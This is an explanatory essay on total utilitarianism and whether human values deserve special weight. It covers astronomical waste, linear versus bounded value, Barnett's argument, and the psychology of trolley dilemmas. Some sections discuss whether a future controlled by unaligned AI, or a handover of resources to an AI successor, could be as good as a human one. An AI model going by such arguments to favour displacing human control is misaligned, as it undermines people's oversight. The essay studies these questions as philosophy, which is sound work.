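# Do human values deserve special weight for a total utilitarian, when most humans are not utilitarians?

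## What the question asks

Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains a greater sum of well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. It descends from the moral philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. Most people do not judge the world this way. They care more for their own families than for strangers, they want wild places to stay wild whatever happens to the animals there, and they don't consider it a loss when children who would have been happy are never born. If such people decide how to use the world's resources, and eventually those beyond the Earth, the result may hold far less well-being than it could. A total utilitarian may therefore have little reason to want people to get their way, even though she wants them all to have good lives. The question is whether she should give special weight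 to what humans want or judge good, and if so, what kind.

### The sum

Total utilitarianism has four parts. Consequences alone settle what is better, so a broken promise is bad only if things go worse because of it. Well-being alone settles how good the consequences are: knowledge, beauty and untouched nature matter only so far as they make some being's life go better. The view is impartial, which means that a given amount of well-being counts the same in a daughter or a stranger, now or in a million years, in a human or in any other creature capable of it. And the value of an outcome is a sum:

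$$W = w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n = n\,\bar{w}$$

Here $w_i$ is the well-being in the life of individual $i$ (negative if the bad in that life outweighs the good), $n$ is the number of individuals who ever live, and $\bar{w}$ is their average well-being. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual form of the theory compares expected sums, found by multiplying each possible $W$ by its probability and adding the results.

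Since $W$ depends on $n$ as well as on $\bar{w}$, more people can make up for worse lives. Suppose world A has 100 people at level 10, a total of 1,000, and world B has 250 people at level 5, a total of 1,250. B is better, though everyone in it is half as well off as everyone in A. (With 200 people in B the two worlds would tie. The average view, a rival theory which looks only at $\bar{w}$, prefers A however many people B has.)

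The same reasoning applies below level 5: slightly more than 100,000 people at level 0.01 would also be better than world A. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion, and *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, ranks it as the most prominent objection to the total view. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Jacob Nebel gives a version that bears directly on human values. He compares ten billion flourishing humans with a far larger number of very simple creatures, such as oysters, whose short lives hold only mild pleasures. The total view seems to imply that the oysters would be better. Many philosophers reject the view because of cases like this. Those who keep it have to accept that being human adds to the total only through the well-being that humans have.

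Nearly all utilitarians treat the theory as a test of which outcomes are better, not as a requirement to do these additions before acting. They advise people to live by ordinary rules about honesty, promises and not killing, because people who try to calculate at every turn do worse. Sidgwick thought that if general happiness grows faster when people act from motives other than the general happiness, a utilitarian should prefer those motives. So it is no problem for a utilitarian that most humans are not utilitarians, unless their aims, acted on with great power over a long time, lead to much worse outcomes than other aims would.

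### Good experience or satisfied wants

What $w$ measures is a further choice. On the hedonistic version, well-being consists in good experience, less bad experience. On the preference version it consists in getting what one wants. (A third account lists goods such as friendship and knowledge, which make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. A total utilitarian can sum those too.)

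The choice hardly matters for most purposes today, because money, health and schooling tend to make people happier and also get them more of what they want. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future, that this agreement depends on present conditions. A civilisation able to design minds could fill the world with beings in constant bliss who know and achieve nothing, or with beings who get everything they want but feel very little.

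The two versions also differ on which beings count. For a hedonist, a machine that pursues goals but has no conscious experience has a $w$ of zero, even if it achieves them. On the preference version, its satisfied goals may still count. Any comparison between a future run by humans and one run by something else therefore depends on which version the utilitarian holds.

### Astronomical waste

Utilitarians have always known that future people count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, put numbers on how many there could be. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, at about $10^{13}$ stars. Advanced technology might draw $10^{42}$ computing operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps $10^{17}$. Dividing gives

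$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

simulated human minds running at once. At a century per life, every century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes $10^{38}$ lives, or roughly $10^{29}$ for each second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom redid the estimate with $10^{10}$ biological humans around each star. The loss still came to more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

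Bostrom concluded that a standard utilitarian should put safety before speed, despite the value lost through delay, and in practice can replace "maximise expected utility" with "minimise existential risk". Galaxies last for billions of years. If the good of settling them is spread over $T$ years, a delay of $d$ years loses a fraction $d/T$ of it, while cutting the risk of never settling them by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it. The two are equal when $d = 0.01\,T$, which is ten million years even if $T$ is only one billion. No one now alive could cause a delay close to that long.

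The argument depends on value continuing to grow as lives are added. The exact figures matter less, and some of the inputs are guesses. Bostrom calls such a measure of value "aggregative", meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less when many others are also doing well. He also assumes that welfare does not count for less when it comes later. He adds that only a significant part of the good has to be aggregative. A view that also values diversity, which grows more slowly than population, could still lead to much the same conclusion.

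### Linear and bounded views

Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value, while on a bounded view, value approaches an upper limit as resources grow.

Total utilitarianism falls on the linear side, though this takes a step to see. For any one person, extra resources soon stop helping much. Bostrom remarks that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of far more modest means. But a total utilitarian need not heap resources on one person. If an amount $r$ supports a life at level $w$, then a stock $R$ supports $R/r$ such lives, and

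$$W = \frac{R}{r}\,w$$

which doubles whenever $R$ does. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum post that accompanies Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, accordingly uses total utilitarianism as its example of a view with no upper limit: with enough happy people, any quantity of value is attainable.

The two kinds of view differ enormously at cosmic scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. On a toy bounded view, the value of using $R$ galaxies well might be $R/(R+1)$. One galaxy would then provide half the maximum value, nine would provide 90 percent, and the remaining billions could add only the last tenth. A total utilitarian therefore has far more reason than someone with this bounded view to care what happens to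 most of the universe.

Linearity has a drawback, which Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge. It implies that a one in 100,000 chance of a nearly ideal future across the galaxies, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed future of a hundred billion free and happy people in our solar system. Many people would call that fanatical and take it as a reason to put a ceiling on value.

But a ceiling does not always change the verdict. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is vast and contains many other civilisations, human actions move the total along only a very short stretch of the curve. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so the view is linear in practice. For the view to behave differently, the ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes and be low enough for humanity to get near it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such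 views have serious problems of their own. Even if they are wrong about that, the worry about wasted resources is not limited to strict total utilitarians.

### From whether to whose

Bostrom's calculation required only one thing of future people's lives, that they be worth living. He thought this a weak assumption about any civilisation able to travel between stars. He also defined an existential risk without mentioning the human species, as one that would destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

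The omission makes no difference for an asteroid, which would leave nobody on Earth to settle space, but it matters a great deal if the threat comes from artificial intelligence. Machines able to displace humanity could presumably build a civilisation and spread through space themselves, so the universe might be full of other beings even if humans died out. Moorhouse and MacAskill account for this possibility by defining "extinction" as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor replacing it.

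The meaning of "astronomical waste" shifted in the same direction. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can), observes that Bostrom used the phrase for the cost of delayed expansion, while later authors mostly use it for the cost of failed or flawed expansion. Once flawed expansion counts as a cost, a utilitarian has to ask what the expanding civilisation would do with the stars it reaches. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, asked in a 2018 essay when humans should be content to have AI successors. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) examined the human side of the comparison, arguing that human preferences are not very utilitarian. "Unaligned" there means only that an AI does not share human preferences, so it need not be hostile or even very strange.

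### What "human values" can mean

The philosophers Michael Dale and Bradford Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, complain that "human values" is a flexible expression whose meaning writers often leave to intuition. They also doubt that AI systems ought to follow human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Both complaints apply well beyond AI. "Human values" can mean at least four things.

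As a consumer, a woman might want a larger house, good food and security for her children. Wanting comfort for herself and her children is different from wanting as much comfort in the world as possible. Barnett expects wants like hers to determine how people would use the wealth from aligned AI far more than moral convictions would.

She also has moral intuitions. She may think that a forest should be left alone, and that a pleasant life inside a machine would be a poor one. People who point out that most humans are not utilitarians mainly have judgements like these in mind.

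Her reflective values are the ones she would endorse after long and well-informed reflection. She might keep her conviction about the forest, or she might drop it after learning what life is like for most of the animals there. No one can simply look up which she would do, and she may never do the reflecting. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that one way a prosperous future could go badly wrong is that the first generation able to lock in its values might lock in unreflective ones.

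Finally, people sometimes use "human values" to mean the well-being or survival of humans. These are things a person may value, rather than a set of values. Barnett treats the wish for the human species to continue as a separate moral outlook. A total utilitarian cares about each human's well-being as much as any other being's, but she gives no additional weight to the survival of the species itself.

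An outcome can satisfy human values in one of these senses but not in another. Humans could live on in comfort under rulers who ignored every human moral judgement. Or they could die out and leave successors who carried on the values humans would have reached by reflection. An argument for giving human values weight in one sense may therefore not support giving them weight in the others.

### How values could get weight

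A utilitarian might favour human values as a means, because she expects more well-being if they shape the future than if something else does. The special weight she gives them is then only as justified as that forecast. If some other set of values would lead to more well-being, she should favour those values instead.

Human preferences might also enter $W$ directly, because on the preference version of the theory, getting what you want is part of well-being. But they would count the same as everyone else's. Bostrom cautiously estimates that the supercluster could hold $10^{23}$ people at once, and the roughly eight billion people alive today are less than one ten-trillionth of that number. In a population that large, their wants about their own lives would barely affect the total. Their wants about the universe as a whole, such as that most of it stay untouched, might matter more, if a utilitarian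 should count wants of that kind at all. For a hedonist, a frustrated wish matters only through its effect on somebody's experience.

Or human values might have independent weight, meaning that they matter apart from how much total well-being they lead to. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention moral outlooks on which human values are distinctively important. If digital minds gained the vote, multiplied, and came to run society, then on such an outlook the future could lose nearly everything worthwhile, even if the digital minds were happy. A total utilitarian, as defined above, cannot agree, because on that view two futures with the same total well-being are equally good, whoever's values produced them.

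The following sections discuss these possibilities in that order because each requires a larger concession from the utilitarian than the one before. She can value human aims as a means without changing her theory, but to give them independent weight, she must either amend the theory or admit that it may be false.

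## The argument that human preferences forgo most of the value available

A utilitarian who values human aims only as a means has to ask how much well-being they would produce. Matthew Barnett gave reasons to expect less than people tend to assume, in December 2023 and again in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* in April 2024. He was writing about AI, because AI systems that do what people want would greatly increase the resources people have to spend. But the argument works for any source of great wealth. It has four premises:

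1. Total utilitarianism does not favour human preferences as such.
2. Few humans are total utilitarians.
3. Some moral intuitions that most people share go against what total utilitarianism recommends.
4. People with great wealth would spend most of it on their own consumption, and little on moral aims of any kind.

Barnett starts from the impartiality of total utilitarianism. He compares a person who wants a luxury wristwatch with an AI that wants to make a paperclip, and sees no greater moral worth in the desire for the watch. In both cases, the value lies in somebody being satisfied. Making a powerful agent's preferences more human therefore increases total well-being only if agents with human preferences go on to create more of it than other agents would.

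They might do so if they were utilitarians, who want there to be more happy beings, but Barnett assumes that few people are. Apart from wanting children, a desire that is weakening across the world, people seldom express a strong wish to add conscious beings to the universe. When they do create such beings, they mostly do so to use them, as with animals raised for meat.

Barnett notes that some common convictions even conflict with utilitarianism. Most people want wild habitats left as they are, although a utilitarian might do more good by changing them or building on them. Total utilitarianism also favours creating many more people if their lives would be happy. Yet as far as Barnett knows, no country with a falling birth rate has considered forcing people to have children, or letting parents sell their children's labour. This is weaker evidence than the habitat example, since a utilitarian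 has ordinary reasons to expect such coercion to make lives worse. Barnett says that humans have a mixture of utilitarian and anti-utilitarian intuitions, and that it is unclear how strong each side is.

The premise about consumption may make these moral opinions matter less than they seem to. Barnett calls consumers' wants indexical because they refer to whoever has them, as in *my* comfort or *my* children. If most resources go to satisfying these wants, moral convictions will govern only a little of what happens, whether the conviction is that forests should be left alone or that happiness should be maximised. Barnett thinks it unclear whether very rich people would run out of selfish wants and have plenty left over for moral aims. People today are far richer than their ancestors, and they don't obviously give away a larger share of their income.

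### Two conclusions

Someone might draw two conclusions from this, which are easy to confuse. The absolute conclusion is that a future in which humans get what they want would fall far short of the best future by utilitarian standards. The comparative conclusion is that such a future is not clearly better than the alternatives, such as one in which unaligned AIs get what they want.

A human future could forgo most of the value available and still be much better than an AI future. If a human future would achieve 1 percent of that value and an AI future 0.01 percent, the human future would be a hundred times better. Conversely, if each would achieve 60 percent, humans would do rather well, but a utilitarian would have no reason to prefer them.

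Barnett tentatively draws the comparative conclusion. He rates the value of aligning AI with human preferences, for a total utilitarian, as unclear and plausibly close to neutral, though it could turn out good or bad. His conclusion depends on further assumptions about unaligned AIs, mainly that they could well be conscious and would pick up human moral concepts from their training data. The absolute conclusion requires no view about AIs, but it does require an estimate of how much well-being ordinary consumption would produce, which the four premises don't provide.

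### How much consumption is worth

Let $a$ be the share of resources that people use for utilitarian ends. Let $e$ be the value that everything else yields per unit of resources, as a fraction of what a utilitarian would get from the same unit. Then the future achieves this share of the maximum:

$$V = a + (1-a)\,e$$

| | $e = 0.001$ | $e = 0.01$ | $e = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a = 0.01$ | 1.1% | 2.0% | 50.5% |
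| $a = 0.10$ | 10.1% | 10.9% | 55.0% |

If $e$ is tiny, the future is worth roughly $a$, and ten times as much utilitarian spending makes it about nine times as good. If $e$ is a half, the same increase hardly matters. So the scarcity of utilitarians leads to the absolute conclusion only if other people's spending is very inefficient at producing well-being. (It could also do harm. With $a = 0.01$, the whole future is worse than nothing once $e$ falls below about −0.01.)

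Barnett doesn't think that $e$ is tiny. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, disagreed in the comments on the April post. He thought nearly all the value would come from people or AIs who set out to create it. He expected only a tiny fraction of the available computing power to go into economic production, only part of that to involve beings that matter morally, and those beings to be much less valuable than ones designed to have good lives.

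Greenblatt and Barnett disagreed partly because Greenblatt had read Barnett as saying that most value would arise among the AI workers who make goods for human consumers. Barnett replied that he had meant only to explain how AIs would most likely become conscious, and that the value he had in mind came from consumption. People consume to satisfy their preferences, including the preference to be happy. If someone buys herself an extremely intense good experience, a utilitarian has no reason to count it for less than the same experience given to her by an altruist.

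Greenblatt could accept that and still disagree, because his objection was about how many beings would exist. He argued that selfish people don't create many other beings, and that about $10^{10}$ humans would be a radically inefficient way to turn the universe's resources into well-being. More generally, he thought deliberate effort is so powerful that whatever exists in large amounts in the future will mostly be there because somebody was trying to make it.

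Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster could run $10^{38}$ human minds at once shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose $10^{10}$ people own all of it, spend it on themselves, and each become $m$ times as well off as one of those minds would have been. Then

$$e = \frac{10^{10}\,m}{10^{38}} = m \times 10^{-28}$$

For $e$ to reach a half, each owner would have to be $5 \times 10^{27}$ times as well off as an ordinary simulated person. Barnett is right that a selfish motive doesn't make happiness less valuable. But his view of consumption holds only if there are minds that can turn almost unlimited resources into happiness, or consumers whose wants happen to create enormous numbers of other happy beings. Nobody can rule these out, but people with human bodies and tastes would provide neither.

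Barnett instead argued from the small number of humans that a larger population of unaligned AIs, each with less wealth, might contain more well-being than a small population made very rich by aligned AI. Greenblatt answered that both amounts would be negligible compared with what deliberate effort could produce. He also wasn't sure the AIs would outnumber the humans, and the two did not reach agreement in the exchange.

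The absolute conclusion combines a low $a$, which Barnett defends, with a low $e$, which Greenblatt defends, but neither holds both. Greenblatt expects a fair amount of resources to go to utilitarian ends, partly because the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they describe as altruism. He did point out that if Barnett is right about how people spend, massive amounts of value would go to waste whether humans or unaligned AIs were in charge. Humanity ought then, he argued, to welcome handing most resources to a carefully built successor with moral views that people could agree were reasonable.

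### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill make the most detailed case for a very small $e$. They ask how good the future is likely to be if people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those are. In the formula, this question concerns the resources outside $a$.

They compare futures with a "best feasible future", which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go for humanity. A mostly-great future has at least half as much value, meaning that it is at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

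They then describe a "common-sense utopia." A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science keeps advancing, and Earth is a natural paradise. There is very little suffering, even among animals and digital minds. Many people would say this is about as good as things could get.

A total utilitarian has to say that this happy society achieves almost none of the value that was possible. In Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill estimated the gap by supposing that the society stays in our solar system until the Sun finishes its red giant phase, in about five billion years. Human civilisation could affect roughly $10^{22}$ stars, so on a linear view this society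 gets less than one part in $10^{22}$ of the value available.

MacAskill doesn't believe that, and he calls it the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism. His objection applies even when the probabilities aren't tiny. Suppose one option guarantees a common-sense utopia, while another has a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a common-sense utopia 20 times the size. The gamble has an expected value of $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ utopias, so a total utilitarian should take it. MacAskill thinks that choice is a problem too, though he adds that views on which value tails off also have serious problems.

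Even a civilisation that settled every star could get very little well-being from each. It might support a few extremely long-lived people where it could have supported many more. It might treat digital minds as property and leave them much worse off than they could have been. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, as most countries today ban most recreational drugs. It might also use up its resources quickly because it cares less about later generations.

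These mistakes could be hard for the people making them to notice. People who are glad to be alive don't miss the others who might have existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with practices such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims did not see these practices as wrong. Their main present-day example is animal farming, which they think may cause enough suffering to cancel most or all of the gains in human well-being over the last few centuries.

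### Value as a product

A single flaw can do this much damage if the value of the future is a product of several factors, so that a low score on one of them drags down the rest. For a total utilitarian it plausibly is one. The well-being that consumers get from the world's resources depends on the share of those resources that supports any minds at all, on how many minds each unit supports, and on how well off those minds are. If consumers reach a tenth of the best possible figure on each, then

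$$e = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

which is the lowest value in the table above.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but the average product is $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, about fifteen times the average. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has a value of 0.033, although its factors average 0.73.

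The model is useful mainly for explaining how a future could look good in most respects and still achieve little of what it might have. Its numbers are not estimates, because nobody knows how many factors there are, and with ten of them the average product would be about 0.001. The factors may also be correlated, since a society that thinks carefully about one moral question will probably think carefully about others, and this would raise the average. And because no factor can go below zero, the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering animals through space.

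### Which views are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures would count as mostly great on it, and "easygoing" if a wide range would. Linear views are fussy partly because they require a civilisation to use most of the resources within reach. On these views, the value of a future also depends heavily on how the civilisation uses those resources. Each parcel of resources contributes to the total separately, so there is a most efficient way to use a parcel, and the best future repeats that use over and over.

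How much this matters depends on how much better the best uses are than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect them to be far better, just as a few cities are far larger than most and a few scientific papers get far more citations. Direct evidence about well-being is limited. In one preliminary survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such answers depend on memory and come from people with similar brains, so they are weak evidence about minds that nobody has built yet.

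The worry remains even if we are unsure how much better the best uses of resources are than typical ones. If there is a 10 percent chance that they are 1,000 times better, and otherwise they are no better, their expected value is still about 100 times that of typical uses.

A view that caps value could make most of the available value easier to achieve only if the cap is low and applies to the difference humanity makes. Even then, a lot depends on how the view combines good and bad.

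Suppose that $x$ units of good are worth $x/(x+1)$, and that the same curve gives the badness of $x$ units of bad. A view might apply the curve to each and then subtract, or it might subtract first and apply the curve to whatever is left. Compare an outcome with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to an outcome with 5 units of good and no bad:

| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply the curve, then subtract | 10/11 − 1/2 ≈ 0.41 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
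| Subtract, then apply the curve | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

Now let one unit be what a single star system can hold, so that common-sense utopia reaches half the maximum. Imagine a civilisation that fills all but one of the $10^{22}$ star systems with good lives and fills the last with suffering. If the view applies the curve to the good and the bad separately and then subtracts, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad takes away a half, so one bad star system cancels about half the value of all the others. On such a view, a future needs relatively little good to be valuable, but it must contain almost nothing bad.

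Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this, and it is the only approach Moorhouse and MacAskill find that is plausibly easygoing. But it also implies, strangely, that a million galaxies of good lives and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad ones cancel out, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the whole future mostly great. So someone who finds total utilitarianism's demands absurd can't easily escape them by putting a ceiling on value.

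### A small fraction of the best

People may hit a narrow target if they aim for it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, compares the case to flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers were trying to build them. We can't infer from a low $e$ how many people will try to produce the best outcomes, or how much they will control.

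In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill estimates that the expected value of the future, given that we survive, is less than 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future. This figure is his judgement rather than the output of a model. Because it is an average, people with very different beliefs could share it. One person might be sure that the future will be nearly a tenth as good as it could be, while another might see almost a one in ten chance of the best future and expect next to nothing otherwise.

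The figure affects what people should work on. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* supposes that we have an 80 percent chance of survival and that the future, if we survive, will be worth 10 percent of the best one. Removing all risk of extinction would raise the expected value from 8 to 10 percent of the best future. Achieving the best future whenever we survive would raise it from 8 to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large. Improving the future we get if we survive from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best would be worth as much as removing all risk of extinction.

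None of this means that a future worth 10 percent of the best, or even one part in $10^{22}$, would be a bad future. On this scale zero stands for extinction, and a bad future would have a negative number. Common-sense utopia, confined to one solar system for five billion years, would contain

$$\frac{10^{11} \times 5 \times 10^{9}}{100} = 5 \times 10^{18}$$

lives of a century each, all of them wonderfully happy. A total utilitarian counts every one of those lives in full. The fraction is tiny only because she divides by something so large, and she should still be delighted by such a future if the alternative were extinction or the world as it is now. What the fraction does affect is which risks she would take to get something better.

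### If variety matters

MacAskill has since proposed a theory that changes which future counts as best. Forethought's *The Saturation View*, a draft he released in April 2026, objects to what he calls total utilitarianism's monoculture problem. With fixed resources, a total utilitarian can do no better than to copy whichever kind of life yields the most well-being per unit of resources until they run out. MacAskill thinks a universe of identical lives would be impoverished, however happy they were. He prefers a world of many different excellent lives, even if it contains somewhat less total well-being.

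He pictures all the possible kinds of experience as a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own place on the map and a small area around it. The more light a place already has, the less another similar experience adds. In MacAskill's simplified version, an amount $x$ of well-being at one place produces brightness

$$\varphi(x) = \frac{x}{x+1}$$

and the value of the world is the brightness of the whole map, minus a matching sum for suffering. Ignore for a moment the light that spills over into neighbouring places. Eight units of well-being at one place are then worth 8/9, or about 0.89. One unit at each of eight places is worth $8 \times 1/2 = 4$. The total well-being is the same, but the varied world is 4.5 times as good.

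Because the map is finite and each place on it has a maximum brightness, total value has an upper limit. If failure leaves nothing of value, a guaranteed outcome worth a tenth of that limit is better than any gamble with less than a one in ten chance of success, however large the prize. Total utilitarianism sets no such limit, so a large enough prize can make a gamble better than the guaranteed outcome even if its chance of success is tiny.

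Applied to Barnett's argument, the theory undermines the formula $a + (1-a)e$, which counts every unit of utilitarian spending at full value. If someone filled galaxies with copies of one blissful mind, further copies would eventually add almost no value. People who want different things and live in different ways might produce more value with the same resources. The value of each unit of spending would also depend on what the other units had produced, so there would be no single $e$ to estimate.

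That doesn't bring common-sense utopia close to the maximum. Forethought's draft favours a version of the theory that behaves almost like total utilitarianism until near-copies become very numerous. It also suggests that reaching the maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. A hundred billion people around one star would presumably leave most of those forms unrealised. They might achieve more than one part in $10^{22}$ of the maximum, but a future that stays small could still lose most of its potential value.

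A total utilitarian would have to give up her theory to accept any of this, since it allows two worlds with the same total well-being to differ in value. She would also face what MacAskill regards as the strongest argument against the view. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then in a world that already contains enough of some kind of suffering, one life barely worth living can outweigh a vast amount more of it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gave a starker version, in which it could be good to move infinitely many people from bliss to torment so that one person can eat an M&M. MacAskill could avoid this by letting the badness of suffering add up without limit. But then value would have an upper limit and no lower limit, and a minute chance of enormous suffering could outweigh a nearly certain utopia.

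## How far people's values depart from utilitarianism

Two of Barnett's premises are about psychology: few people are total utilitarians, and most people share some moral intuitions that conflict with the theory. Psychologists have studied utilitarian judgement for at least two decades, mostly with trolley problems, but people's answers to these are weak evidence of how they would use great wealth. There is less evidence on the judgements that matter more for a large future, such as whether it is good to create happy people, and some of it complicates Barnett's claims.

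### Degrees of utilitarianism

Hardly anyone outside academic philosophy applies utilitarianism as an explicit theory. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) therefore treat it as a matter of degree and distinguish two ways in which a person's moral thinking can resemble it. One is impartial beneficence, an equal concern for everyone's well-being, even when this requires great personal sacrifice. The other is acceptance of instrumental harm, a willingness to hurt or kill innocent people when this leads to a better outcome. A utilitarian has both, but other people may have only one. A woman might give away most of her income and still refuse to kill one person to save five, and an egoist might have no objection to killing as such while caring only about himself.

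The researchers built a questionnaire to measure people's views on beneficence and harm. They collected 94 statements and asked eleven moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer, how well each one separated utilitarians from other people. They then asked 960 people online to rate each statement on a revised list of 77, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and looked for groups of statements that the same people tended to agree with. The final questionnaire has nine statements. Five are about beneficence, including one that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to somebody whose kidneys have failed. Four are about harm, including one that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this is necessary to stop a bomb from killing hundreds. People who agreed with one group of statements were only slightly more likely to agree with the other, but among moral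 philosophers the link was strong.

In a second sample of 282 people, 50 scored above the midpoint on both groups of statements, 67 on beneficence alone, and 118 on neither. The midpoint means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, so those 50 people (18 percent) may only have leaned towards utilitarianism. Convinced utilitarians are presumably much rarer. Still, 117 of the 282 people, about four in ten, leaned towards impartial beneficence.

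Someone could agree strongly with all nine statements without being a total utilitarian, because none of them is about animals or about creating new people. They could, for example, see no point in settling a second planet.

### Trolleys

Most of the research has used versions of one story, in which a trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the loop version, that track loops back toward the five, so the trolley would still hit them if the one person's body didn't stop it. In the footbridge version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man into the trolley's path. A utilitarian who considered only the number of deaths would sacrifice the one person in all three versions.

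*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 website visitors, at least 200 from each country. Averaged across countries, 81 percent endorsed the sacrifice in the switch version, 72 percent in the loop version and 51 percent in the footbridge version. The order was the same in every country. The visitors chose to take part, and the researchers estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* also reports high acceptance of the sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, so the result isn't limited to students and people who volunteer for online studies.

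It doesn't follow that half the world is utilitarian. Kahane and colleagues asked 282 participants how wrong it would be to sacrifice someone in three dilemmas like the footbridge. The more participants accepted instrumental harm, the less wrong they thought the sacrifice (a correlation of −0.32), and the same was true of beneficence (−0.21). The link with beneficence accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in answers, and *Beyond Trolleyology*, an article about research on moral dilemmas, describes it as unreliable. Kahane and colleagues had earlier found that people who endorsed the sacrifice were no more concerned for the greater good in other matters, such as giving to people in poor countries, and sometimes less.

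People's answers to trolley problems also vary with details that a utilitarian would ignore. In an experiment that the psychologists Caviola and Greene describe in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, 59 percent approved of using a switch to drop the man through a trap door, but only 31 percent approved of pushing him by hand. A later study in 45 countries found that physical force affected people's judgements around the world. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) consider that study's results broadly consistent with those of Awad and colleagues.

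Jiang and Harvey asked 94 English participants and a Chinese sample how likely they would be to make the sacrifice, and how many people out of 100 would find it morally acceptable. In both countries, participants thought other people would accept the sacrifice more readily than they themselves would make it. Earlier studies that asked people for their own moral opinion found the opposite gap. In one, 85 percent said they would make the sacrifice, but only 65 percent thought it permissible. So the percentages depend a good deal on whether researchers ask what people would do, what they think is right, or what they think others would accept.

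People's answers may also depend on what is safe to say. Awad and colleagues found less support for the sacrifice in countries where people have few opportunities to form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three versions. Other research had found that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy. Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing it is riskier where friends are hard to replace, and that people there may avoid expressing this opinion or even holding it.

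### Large numbers

Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste depends on value growing as lives are added, but people's feelings don't grow that way, a pattern psychologists call scope insensitivity. As Caviola and Greene put it, saving 1,000 lives feels about the same as saving 10, and one identifiable victim can move people more than a hundred anonymous ones.

In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Critics have pointed out that the questionnaire described even the largest number as only about 2 percent of the birds, so respondents may have thought of all three losses as minor. Willingness to pay is also an imperfect measure of how good people think something is. Someone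 could think that saving 200,000 birds is a hundred times as good as saving 2,000 and still not offer a hundred times as much, because she has other uses for her money.

Studies of human extinction avoid some of these problems. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought humanity needs to prevent extinction. But they didn't think extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity and allowed the survivors to recover.

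To a total utilitarian, a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99 percent of the world's eight billion people. It kills only 80 million more, but it also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come afterwards, which on Bostrom's figures could be $10^{38}$ people for every century that a supercluster is settled. More of the participants saw extinction as uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species than when it was about humans, perhaps because human deaths take up people's attention.

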